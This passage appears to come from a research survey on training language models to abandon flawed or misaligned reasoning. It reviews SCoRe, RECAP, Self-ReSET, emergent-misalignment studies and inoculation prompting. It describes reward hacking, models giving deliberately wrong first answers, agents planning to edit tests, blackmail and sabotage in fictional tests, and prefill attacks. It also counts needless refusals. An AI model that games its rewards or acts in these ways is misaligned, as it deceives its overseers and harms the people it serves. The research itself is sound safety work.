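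Surprisingly, the model's own errors helped less than the weaker model's, even though the argument for on-policy data is that a model needs practice with the mistakes it makes itself. A likely reason is that its own errors were out of date. In a separate run with openings of fixed length, the model's old errors at first lowered its accuracy far more than the weaker model's did. Late in training, when the model had largely outgrown them, they lowered it by only 2.2 points, compared with 3.9 for the weaker model's errors. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Xu and colleagues did not refresh the model's errors, so the comparison does not show that a weaker model's errors are better than the model's own current ones.

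The method also worked for an agent. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model took over after a weaker model had acted, so it had to deal with what the weaker model had already done and could not just reject its reasoning. Success in unfamiliar houses rose from 79.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 88.1%, and in familiar ones from 80.7% to 96.3%.

None of the benchmark averages show worse performance on clean problems, but the 4-billion-parameter model's responses were longer during training, averaging 1,843 tokens compared with 974 under ordinary reinforcement learning. Each training step also took 37% longer.

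In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues at MIT (2025) tested a cruder source of errors by having GPT-4o-mini write a single faulty first step for competition problems. The faults included calculation errors, such as flipped signs and dropped terms, and reasoning errors, such as misapplied rules and unjustified inferences. They trained Qwen3-4B on 500 problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, and tested it on 100 others.

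| Training | Clean problems | Problems with a flawed first step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning, no flawed steps | 41% | 19% |
| Calculation errors only | 37% | 21% |
| Reasoning errors only | 38% | 23% |
| Both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

Ordinary training raised accuracy on clean problems by 10 points but did not help at all after a flawed step. Training on both kinds of error kept the 10 points and seemed to add some robustness, while training on only one kind lost 3 or 4 points on clean problems. The differences between the trained models are too small to rely on. With 100 problems, the 5-point advantage after a flawed step is less than one standard error, and the paper says the overlap rules out strong conclusions. The prompt also told the model to correct any errors it noticed, so the scores may overstate how well it would recover unprompted.

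### When a bonus makes it pay to be wrong

Starting from a supplied error has another advantage, which is that the model earns nothing for producing the error. The incentive changes if the model writes its own first attempt and the developer pays for improvement. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 when the first and second attempts are right and 0 when they are wrong, and add a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$. The total is

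$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = (1-\alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, a correct first answer lowers the total reward. With $\alpha = 10$, a model that answers correctly twice gets 2, while one that answers wrongly and then correctly gets 11. A coding agent rewarded this way for dropping bad plans would get the most reward by starting every task with a stated plan to edit the test and then dropping it.

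*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* describes SCoRe, a method that uses a bonus with $\alpha = 10$. The model answers a question, reads a standard instruction saying that its solution might contain an error, and answers again. Researchers at Google DeepMind credited each attempt only with its own reward, so a wrong first answer earned nothing from the bonus.

| First attempt, second attempt | Total for the run | Credit to first attempt | Credit to second attempt |
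|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, right | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | −9 | 1 | −10 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each attempt is credited only with its own reward, the first always gets a higher reward for being right, and so does the second, by 11 points whether or not the first was right. Sharing the total between the attempts would undo this incentive. If the first attempt were also credited with 80% of the second attempt's reward, it would get 8.8 in a run that went from wrong to right and only 1.8 in one that was right throughout.

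In the first of two training stages, only the second attempt earned a reward, and a penalty kept the model's first attempts close to the original model's. The second stage rewarded both attempts, added the bonus and relaxed the penalty. The researchers introduced the penalty to address a problem nearly opposite to deliberate error: under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model gave the best first answer it could and then left it unchanged. That strategy earned as much reward on the training questions as learning to correct.

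On the MATH competition problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy originally fell from 52.6% on its first attempt to 41.4% on its second. After SCoRe training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4% between attempts. Most of this change came from keeping right answers. The model changed 1.4% of answers from right to wrong, down from 15.8%, and 5.8% from wrong to right, up from only 4.6%. Correction improved more in programming, where Gemini 1.0 Pro changed 15.2% of answers from wrong to right, up from 7.9%.

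There was little sign of deliberate error. When the researchers removed the bonus, first-attempt accuracy on MATH stayed at 60.0%, and second-attempt accuracy fell to 62.6%. On the programming test, first-attempt accuracy was 1.3 points lower after SCoRe than before, a difference of about two problems.

Later results were less favourable. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, retrained two open models with SCoRe and compared them with copies rewarded only for a correct single answer. Averaged over nine benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's first-answer accuracy was 55.3% with SCoRe and 54.1% with the simpler reward. Gemma-2 9B scored 32.9% with SCoRe and 37.0% with the simpler reward, and the SCoRe results varied widely between training runs. The penalty that limits changes to first attempts could explain the shortfall, so the shortfall does not prove that the model was erring on purpose.

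SCoRe also did not make either model much better at defending a correct answer. When another model argued for a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B kept its correct one 53.3% of the time before any training and 49.1% after SCoRe. Gemma-2 9B's rate rose from 25.1% to 28.9%.

Abbasloo and Cheng report that models in their own code did deliberately give worse first answers, though they don't say under which reward. In their method, the model answers, writes a case against its answer, rules on whether that case is right, and answers again. Both answers and the ruling share a single score, so the first answer isn't credited separately, and only the reward sizes can discourage the model from getting it wrong on purpose. Each correct answer earns 1 and a correct ruling earns 0.4. A correct final answer earns 2 instead if the first answer and the case against it were both wrong. A model that is right throughout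 earns 2.4. One that starts wrong and ends right earns at most the same, so it gains nothing from a deliberate error and risks ending on a wrong answer.

First answers improved under this reward, from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B. Qwen3-8B also became much more likely to keep a correct answer when the challenge was wrong, doing so 88.9% of the time. But it accepted a correct challenge only 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. Kim and colleagues' models showed the opposite pattern, recovering better from wrong openings but making less use of correct ones. A test of recovery therefore needs correct openings as well as wrong ones, because otherwise a model that is generally ready to change course may appear to have good judgement.

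### Giving credit step by step

Another approach lets the model write the whole run and credits its parts differently. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 88% of failed mathematics solutions had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning penalises those steps as heavily as the error.

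Liu and colleagues used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution for correctness, to find the first wrong step in each failed run. Every token in a correct run gets a value of 1. In a failed run, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. Training then subtracts the group's average from each token's value. Suppose two of four runs succeed, and the other two go wrong after 40% of their length. The runs' average values are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the group's average is 0.6. Tokens in the successful runs end up with +0.4, those before the first error in the failed runs with −0.1, and the rest with −0.6. For their more capable model, Liu and colleagues raised the −0.1 to zero. If all four runs fail in this way, the tokens before the first error get +0.3 and the rest get −0.2, whereas with ordinary training the model would learn nothing from the group.

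The method raised the average score on eight mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 1.9 points over ordinary reinforcement learning in three Qwen3 models. It also created a new way to exploit the reward, because the process reward model scored whatever the model being trained labelled as a step. That model learned to split its work into many tiny steps, which placed more of its text before the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by withholding the reward from the last stretch of text before the error.

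The method has two gaps in how it treats recovery. It looks for errors only in failed runs, so if the agent plans to edit the test, then objects to that plan and repairs the code instead, the plan still gets full credit. If the agent objects but fails to repair the code, the objection gets the same penalty as the plan, because both come after the first error.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recycling Failures*, replaced the faulty part of a run instead of penalising it. A process reward model located the first wrong step in a promising failed run, and DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the solution from that point. The model then trained on its own correct opening by reinforcement learning, and on DeepSeek-R1's continuation by a form of imitation. They did this only when at least two runs in a group had failed, because correcting a lone failure would give every run the same reward and leave the model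 nothing to learn from.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 39.2% |
| Process reward model's scores added to the reward | 37.7% |
| Teacher replaces the whole run | 43.4% |
| Weaker teacher rewrites from the first error | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 rewrites from the first error | 46.6% |

The teacher accounts for much of the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning. Keeping the model's own correct opening added a further 3.2 points, and even with a weaker teacher this worked better than full replacement. Adding the process reward model's scores directly to the reward made the model worse, and Liu and colleagues found the same with a similar method. In both studies, the scores were more useful for locating errors than as a reward to maximise.

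Like the corrected runs of Lyu and colleagues, these repaired runs teach the model to avoid errors rather than recover from them. Neither method examines successful runs that include an error. A developer could extend the search for errors to those runs and withhold credit from the bad step alone. In the running example, B and C would keep their reward and A would lose it, so training would discourage the plan however well the agent recovered from it. Neither study tried this. It would require a detector that recognises a misaligned plan as reliably as a process reward model recognises a wrong calculation, and the critic that Slinko and colleagues used on coding runs missed most of the harmful steps.

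## How examples of misaligned reasoning affect a model's wider conduct

The methods described so far aim to stop a model from repeating a particular bad step, but training on misaligned reasoning may also affect its wider conduct. An agent trained on plans to edit tests might become less honest in conversations unrelated to code, because some kinds of writer produce such plans far more often than others, and the agent may learn to imitate those writers in other ways too.

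### What a bad plan suggests about its writer

Language models learn from text by many different writers, and a model predicts a passage better if it infers what kind of person wrote it. A plan to deceive someone reveals more about the writer's character than an arithmetic mistake does, since honest and dishonest people make about as many of those mistakes. Training on such plans could therefore make a model more likely to write other things a deceptive person would.

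Suppose the coding agent's text could come from either a careful programmer or an unscrupulous one. The table gives invented probabilities that each would write that text.

| Text | Careful programmer | Unscrupulous programmer | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong sum | 2% | 2% | even |
| The plan to edit the test | 2% | 60% | 30 to 1 for unscrupulous |
| The objection and repair, given the plan | 80% | 2% | 40 to 1 for careful |
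| Plan, objection and repair together | 1.6% | 1.2% | 4 to 3 for careful |

On these figures, a complete recovery is almost no evidence about who wrote it, because the evidence from the objection and repair roughly cancels the evidence from the plan. A loss mask over the plan leaves only the objection and repair as training targets, and these strongly favour the careful programmer. Without a mask, which programmer the sequence favours depends on how rarely careful programmers make such plans. If they made them 0.2% of the time instead of 2%, the complete sequence would favour the unscrupulous programmer by 7.5 to 1.

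The argument only suggests what to look for, because fine-tuning does not literally calculate these odds. Experiments have confirmed the argument's first part, that narrow training on bad text can change a model's conduct much more widely.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct by a model after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

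In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training models on incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

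Training on incorrect mathematics answers also had this effect, which complicates the contrast between misaligned reasoning and a wrong sum. But another model had written those answers to be wrong on purpose, and the training set contained thousands of them. Constant errors may suggest a writer who misleads people in a way that occasional slips do not. The distinction between mistaken and misaligned reasoning therefore depends partly on how the errors appear in the data.

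Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into separate features. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misconduct, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed misconduct. This is good evidence that fine-tuning made the models draw more on a character that the original model could already represent.

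Reinforcement learning can also cause broad misalignment, even without examples of bad text. When a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, the model became broadly misaligned and sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona in its chains of thought. Reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. An agent that learns to edit tests may therefore become less trustworthy at work without also recommending crimes.

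*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that, in most cases, stopping fine-tuning early completely prevented wider misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance gained on the task. Medical advice was an exception, because the misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. The training examples there were harmful advice, which is closer to a misaligned plan than insecure code is.

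### Whether a correction changes the lesson

No published experiment appears to have taken data known to cause emergent misalignment, added a correction after each bad passage, and measured the model's wider conduct. The anti-scheming researchers left such examples out. GPT-4o-mini cheated more after training on solutions that all ended honestly, so a good ending doesn't always prevent a model from learning to cheat. However, that experiment measured only cheating on code.

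In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) tested a related remedy, replacing bad answers in the training data with correct ones. The data combined 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on this data without any replacements gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of open-ended questions, not counting incoherent answers.

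| Share of bad advice changed | Misaligned answers after deleting it | Misaligned answers after replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad advice barely helped, because the other half was enough to cause the effect. Correct answers helped much more, and their content seems to have mattered, since rewording a tenth of the bad advice without correcting it left the rate at 29.6%. Replacing a quarter of the bad advice with correct answers to different medical questions also lowered the rate, to 23.1%.

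The same pattern appeared in a model trained on 605 examples of reward hacking. Deleting a quarter of the examples left its hacking score unchanged at about 63 out of 100, while replacing that quarter with honest answers lowered the score by 21 points. Good examples therefore seem to offset bad ones in the same data. This is encouraging for recovery training, where each correction is a good example. However, no example showed a bad answer followed by a correction, so the model did not learn to retract its own bad answers.

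In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used training text that was closer in form to a recovery. They divided their pretraining text into short passages and inserted a label after each one marking it as safe or unsafe. They followed each unsafe label with a signal to stop writing.

One study tested the effect of adding verdicts on text to a model's training data. It used an artificial world of drugs and their effects, and all instructions for causing harm were removed from the data. A model trained on this data alone still gave harmful instructions in 30.6% of cases when an attacker wrote the first words of its answer, and in 43.2% after further, harmless fine-tuning. Adding verdicts reduced these rates to 7.6% and 2.2%. Practice at judging text evidently helped, but the test measured resistance to attacks, not emergent misalignment. Since neither model had trained on the harmful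 instructions, the results also don't show that a verdict cancels the effect of the bad text before it.

### Which tokens carry the effect

A developer who masks bad reasoning normally decides what to cover by reading it. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, instead measured which words fine-tuning had affected most. They took a Llama model that bad medical advice had already made misaligned, and compared its probability for each word of that advice with the original model's. The score for token $t$ is

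$$s_t = \log P_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A word scores 2.3 if fine-tuning raised its probability from 1% to 10%. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total positive score. Many of these tokens were words that made the advice sound more certain than it should have been, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", and few were medical terms.

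They then fine-tuned smaller models on the same advice, masking the 40% of tokens that had scored highest. As a control, they masked the same number of tokens at random. They repeated the whole procedure with Qwen models.

| Fine-tuning on bad medical advice | Misaligned answers, Llama 1B | Misaligned answers, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
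| Highest-scoring 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The masked words stayed in the context, so a model can read bad advice throughout training without becoming broadly misaligned. The result also suggests that which tokens the mask covers matters more than how many. A random mask over 40% of the text, which covers about 40% of the harmful words, gave no protection. A mask based on the labels of an inaccurate critic, like the one Slinko and colleagues used, might not prevent emergent misalignment either.

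The words that most change a model's general conduct may also lie outside the obvious bad step, for instance in an earlier reassurance that loosening the test is fine. One could find such passages by training a disposable copy of the agent on the recoveries without a mask, then scoring every word up to the objection.

These results call for caution because Masud and Parvez trained each model only once, and the masked Llama model's 0.4% was 3 misaligned answers out of 800. High-scoring words also tended to have low probabilities under the original model. Masking them therefore removed more of the training signal than masking random words did, and part of the benefit may have come from learning less overall. The masked model was about twice as uncertain about each word of unseen bad advice, though much less of this increase came from medical terms than from words expressing certainty. Masking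 low-scoring words that were equally improbable would be a better control. In Qwen, low probability also largely explained why words expressing certainty scored highly.

Reading the text can work better than using scores of this kind. When Epifano used a training-based score to choose which 685 examples to correct, 25.1% of the model's answers were misaligned. The figure was 22.3% when another model picked the most harmful advice instead, which cost only a few dollars. Both methods chose whole examples, many of which mix harmless and harmful words, so the comparison does not show which would be better at choosing individual tokens.

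### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad text as a training target but changes the prompt before it. For example, a developer training a model on dangerous advice adds an instruction telling it to give such advice deliberately. An obedient assistant would also write the bad text when given this instruction, so the text is no longer evidence of an unscrupulous writer. The model can then learn to follow the instruction instead of changing its default behavior. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

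A developer could adapt this to recovery by telling the agent to start with a bad plan, then keeping that instruction in place while training on the plan and its correction. In the experiment where GPT-4o-mini learned to cheat from honest solutions, the researchers removed the instruction encouraging cheating before training on the responses. On this account, that also removed the innocent explanation for the model's remarks about passing tests.

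*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* moves the explanation earlier, to midtraining, the stage between a model's main training and its fine-tuning. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, named by a new marker token. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the marker in the prompt, and tested it without the marker. Its rate of risky advice was 21%, compared with 49% for a model without this preparation, and its rate of other misconduct was 17%, compared with 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more and other misconduct about as much.

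Masking the loss on the marker made these models safer, though the difference appeared only after the risky-advice training. The reason is poorly understood. A model that learns to produce the marker may also learn to enter the mode without being told to. If so, training a model to produce even a single token, rather than only including that token as context, can change its conduct.

Adding more of these documents did not always help. In a separate series of models, the rate of risky advice was lowest at 300 million tokens, where it was 26%, and rose to 38% at 1.8 billion. The researchers suspect that the descriptions of misconduct eventually outweighed the statements confining it to the special mode. Recovery examples also contain bad text followed by a correction that qualifies it, so adding more of them may not keep making a model safer.

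### Misconduct that returns in familiar settings

A model can pass the usual tests for emergent misalignment and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. With no special prompt, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When the same questions came with an instruction to format answers as Python strings, the share rose to 22.3% in the model trained on only 20% insecure code.

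An everyday topic can also trigger misaligned answers. Another model was trained on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes containing poison and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. None of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on good examples may hide the problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to stop a model trained on insecure code from giving misaligned answers in their tests. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found misaligned answers when the prompt contained a coding cue. Epifano reduced the medical model's rate of misaligned answers from 28.5% to 2.4% with a short round of training on corrected medical advice. The same amount of training on ordinary conversation reduced it to 14.9%.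 Epifano did not test prompts resembling the original bad data.

Inoculation prompting has this weakness too, since prompts worded like the training instruction can bring back the misconduct even if they have the opposite meaning. In the midtraining study, telling the model that it was in "simulation" mode raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 43%, although the prompt did not contain the marker. Dubiński and colleagues found that the problem was smaller, but still present, when the training responses came from the model itself or included reasoning. This finding gives some support for using on-policy recovery data.

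A coding agent will do its normal work in settings that resemble recovery training, so a developer who tested it only with general questions might miss most of the harm. The tests should also include ordinary coding tasks, prompts formatted like the training data, and tasks in which the agent sees a record of earlier misconduct.

### Training on good reasoning only

The alternative is to leave bad reasoning out and improve the good examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. Claude Sonnet 4 took a misaligned action in an average of 22% of runs across tests of whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

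Training the model on about 10,000 responses to similar temptations, keeping only those in which it had behaved well, lowered its rate of misbehavior to 15%. New responses were then generated with an extra instruction that encouraged attention to ethics and honesty, and the instruction was removed before training. These responses explained more fully why the model was refusing, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. A larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

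Training on a quite different dataset of 3 million tokens worked as well. The model advised users who faced ethical dilemmas, but was never put in a tempting situation itself. Having Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for its conduct was important, as the misalignment rate was 19% without that step. Training on the dataset also improved behaviour in a broader set of tests, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to recognise the temptation tests.

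These good examples still contained bad ideas. The better refusals discussed the ethics of the situation, while the weaker ones tended to pass over the misaligned option. After training on the advice data, the model listed blackmail among its options in one response and explained why it was wrong. By the earlier definition this is consideration, not onset, because the model never commits to blackmail. All the training responses were explanations to users, with separate chains of thought switched off, so they are only indirect evidence of what would work for hidden reasoning.

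Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier in training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion of midtraining, and varied what the text said about AI. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of imagined situations. The questions came in two sets, and the researchers had generated training documents about similar situations only for the first.

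| Training text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on aligned documents kept its advantage after later training in instruction following and safety. When prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, it had a misalignment rate of 9% on the first set, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the documents did not protect the model from emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned it on bad examples.

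OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

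The aligned documents still gave the best results on multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues. In most conversation tests, however, both kinds of document worked about equally well, and at least as well as adding no documents. When the models acted as agents, the tests showed no overall difference. A model may therefore learn how a good AI would answer a question about a situation without behaving better when it has to act in one.

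Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI systems, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning. The contrast with OpenAI's results could be due to the different documents or to the reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless behaviour in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments but only correct answers in OpenAI's.

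### What a model may lose without bad examples

Leaving every bad example out of the training data might make a model less able to recognise its own bad plans. During reinforcement learning, an agent could still discover that editing a test earns a reward. If it had never read about reward hacking, it might have less reason to treat this as cheating. A model trained this way would start fewer bad plans but might correct a smaller share of them.

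The results of Tice and colleagues fit this argument. Removing discussion of AI helped much less than adding documents about aligned AI, many of which describe a system that considers a misaligned action and rejects it. But the added documents also contained far more examples of good conduct, so the comparison does not show that the rejected actions helped. OpenAI found that documents about misaligned AI often helped as much as those about aligned AI, which is harder to explain by good examples alone. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may have made misconduct easier for the model to recognise during later training.

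Removing knowledge also has a drawback. In the artificial world of drugs, Li and colleagues found that leaving out every mention of a harmful effect reduced successful attacks almost to zero but also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. With the safety verdicts, the model's accuracy was 75%.

A model can learn what misconduct looks like without practising committing itself to bad plans. It can learn from masked text, from descriptions of other systems, or from responses that raise a bad option only to reject it. But knowing that a plan is bad is different from dropping one already under way. Some agents recognised a shortcut and submitted it anyway. To find out whether good examples alone are enough, researchers would have to start two models partway through the same misaligned plans, one trained only on good examples and the other on recoveries, and compare what they do.

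## Training models to abandon misaligned reasoning

The main attempts to train models out of misaligned reasoning concern harmful requests. For example, a user asks for help with a crime, and the model's chain of thought starts working out an answer when it should refuse. Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous. A model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer, so a study of recovery also has to count needless refusals.

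### Starting again with a reset token

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method that gives models a special reset token. When a model writes this token, the software hides the earlier part of the response from the user, but that text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer.

They began with supervised fine-tuning, using a safe and an unsafe response to each harmful request. A safety classifier picked out an opening of the unsafe response that was already recognisably unsafe, and they trained the model to follow this opening with the reset token and the safe response. They masked the loss on the unsafe opening so that training would not make it more likely. The method had little effect. Llama 3 8B reset on only 0.2% of harmful prompts and gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of them, compared with 5.3% for a version trained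 without resets.

Preference training worked much better. It takes a better and a worse response to the same prompt and widens the gap between their log-probabilities. Here, the better response was an unsafe opening $A$ followed by a recovery $R$, made up of the reset token and a safe answer. The worse response was the same opening followed by the rest of the unsafe answer, $U$. The opening cancels out of the gap:

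$$\log P_\theta(A, R \mid x) - \log P_\theta(A, U \mid x) = \log P_\theta(R \mid x, A) - \log P_\theta(U \mid x, A)$$

Much like a loss mask, these pairs therefore don't directly train the model toward or away from the bad opening. After this second stage, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of the prompts, compared with 5.2% after preference training without resets.

The model now reset on 49.9% of the harmful prompts, although the version without resets had rarely given an unsafe answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model sometimes reset after a safe opening. It might also have started badly more often, since nothing in these pairs discouraged that. But when the researchers made the reset token much less probable, unsafe answers about doubled, to roughly 3%, still below the 5.2% for the version without resets. Bad openings had therefore probably not become much more common,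 though the model may have recovered from some of them without the token.

Zhang and colleagues warn that reasoning errors may be harder to spot than unsafe text, which is often easy to recognise once a model has written it. A plan to edit a test could be as hard to spot as a reasoning error.

### RECAP

Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, uses ordinary text instead of a special token, and reinforcement learning instead of pairs. It starts the model's chain of thought with 500 words that lead in the wrong direction. For a harmful request, the words come from a small model with weak safety training. The researchers sampled five chains of thought from it per request and kept one that a safety classifier judged unsafe. For a harmless request that sounds dangerous, the words come from a copy of the small model fine-tuned to refuse too much.

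The model then continues from this opening. If it follows the opening's reasoning, it complies with the harmful request or refuses the harmless one, and gets a low reward. The reward depends only on the final response, and the model is updated only on the tokens it wrote itself, as in the flawed-start training on mathematics. The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that sounded dangerous, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the requests got a misleading opening, and the mathematics problems got none.

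The table compares RECAP with standard reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Both models had already been trained on R1's output. The disguised requests hide a harmful purpose behind role-play or misleading wording, and XSTest consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model and training | Safe, plain harmful requests | Safe, after an unsafe opening | Safe, disguised requests | Helpful, XSTest |
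|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 57.8% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 90.4% |
| 8B, standard | 96.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 78.0% |
| 8B, RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| 14B, before training | 68.7% | 49.2% | 34.4% | 96.0% |
| 14B, standard | 99.0% | 80.5% | 77.6% | 96.8% |
| 14B, RECAP | 99.0% | 98.1% | 91.7% | 96.8% |

On plain harmful requests, standard training did almost as well as RECAP. When the reasoning began with an unsafe opening, standard training left a large gap, which RECAP nearly closed. RECAP also gained 14 to 16 points on disguised requests, a result that matters more for ordinary use because the models wrote all of their own reasoning. Its gain on XSTest is less impressive because it mostly comes from avoiding a loss, as standard training had lowered the 8B model's helpfulness by 12 points. RECAP did not improve the 14B model's score, which standard training had not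 lowered.

Mathematics scores stayed level or rose slightly. Human annotators read 250 responses to harmful requests and judged 92.8% of RECAP's safe, compared with 82.0% after standard training, so the result does not depend on an automatic judge's scoring. When Peng and colleagues applied the reset-token method to the 8B model, it did worse than RECAP, with 67.5% safe responses after an unsafe opening and 75.0% on XSTest.

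Models trained with RECAP also stayed safer under deliberate attack. When the researchers pushed the 8B model back towards unsafe reasoning three times in a row, 97.4% of its responses remained safe, compared with 69.7% after standard training. Against five kinds of attack that neither model had seen in training, RECAP raised the share of safe responses from 52–71% to 79–88%, though a determined attacker would still often succeed.

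### How many bad starts a model needs

Peng and colleagues then varied the share of harmful requests that had an unsafe opening, using the 8B model and no misleading openings on harmless requests. As the share rose from 25% to 100%, safety first improved and then got worse, while helpfulness on harmless requests fell. At 100%, the model never practised starting a safe chain of thought on a harmful request, and they report that it failed to learn to do so. It was still safer than after standard training, but less safe than when only some of the harmful requests had unsafe openings.

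This fits the earlier point that training only on flawed starts does not make the model less likely to produce them. Using an unsafe opening for half of the harmful requests was the best compromise here, though the right share may differ for other models and tasks.

Lengthening the opening from 100 to 500 words generally made the model safer without making it less helpful. At 700 words, both safety and helpfulness scores dropped, probably because the supplied text contained so much of the reasoning that the model relied on it.

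Training with safe openings left the model markedly less safe than training with no openings. Peng and colleagues explain that the model could earn its reward by continuing the opening, so it did not learn to change course. Xu and colleagues saw the same result with correct openings in mathematics. Evidently, starting partway through an answer does not help by itself. The safe-opening control has a weakness, though. Training discards groups in which every run scores well, and this would happen often after a safe opening, so the model may have had less to learn from.

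### Practising on the model's own unsafe reasoning

*Self-ReSET* criticises RECAP for using a fixed set of openings from another model. Such a set covers only a small fraction of the ways a model can go wrong, and goes out of date as the model's failures change during training. The paper raises the same objection to supervised recovery data, which teaches a model to copy an expert's corrections to particular pieces of text.

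Self-ReSET therefore collects the openings from the model as it trains:

1. The model answers ordinary prompts, half of them harmful, while a guard model labels its chain of thought as safe or unsafe at every token.
2. If two tokens in a row get the unsafe label, the software cuts the text at the first unsafe token and stores the opening.
3. The model writes a group of new continuations from each stored opening.
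4. A continuation earns 1 if the final response is safe and, for harmless requests, not a refusal. Otherwise it earns 0.

New failures replace the oldest ones in the store. Training uses stored openings first and returns to ordinary prompts when the store is empty, so ordinary prompts should make up more of the training as failures become rarer. RECAP, by contrast, fixes the mixture in advance.

The table gives the share of safe responses to disguised requests, from the same benchmark that Peng and colleagues used.

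| Model | Standard reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

Self-ReSET performed best with all three models, without a large increase in needless refusals. RECAP did not help Qwen3-8B, which the researchers take as a sign that fixed openings become less useful as models reason better. That conclusion looks premature, because Peng and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B from 80.7% to 90.7% on the same benchmark, and openings from an unrelated Llama model worked almost as well as those from a Qwen model. The results may differ because of training details.

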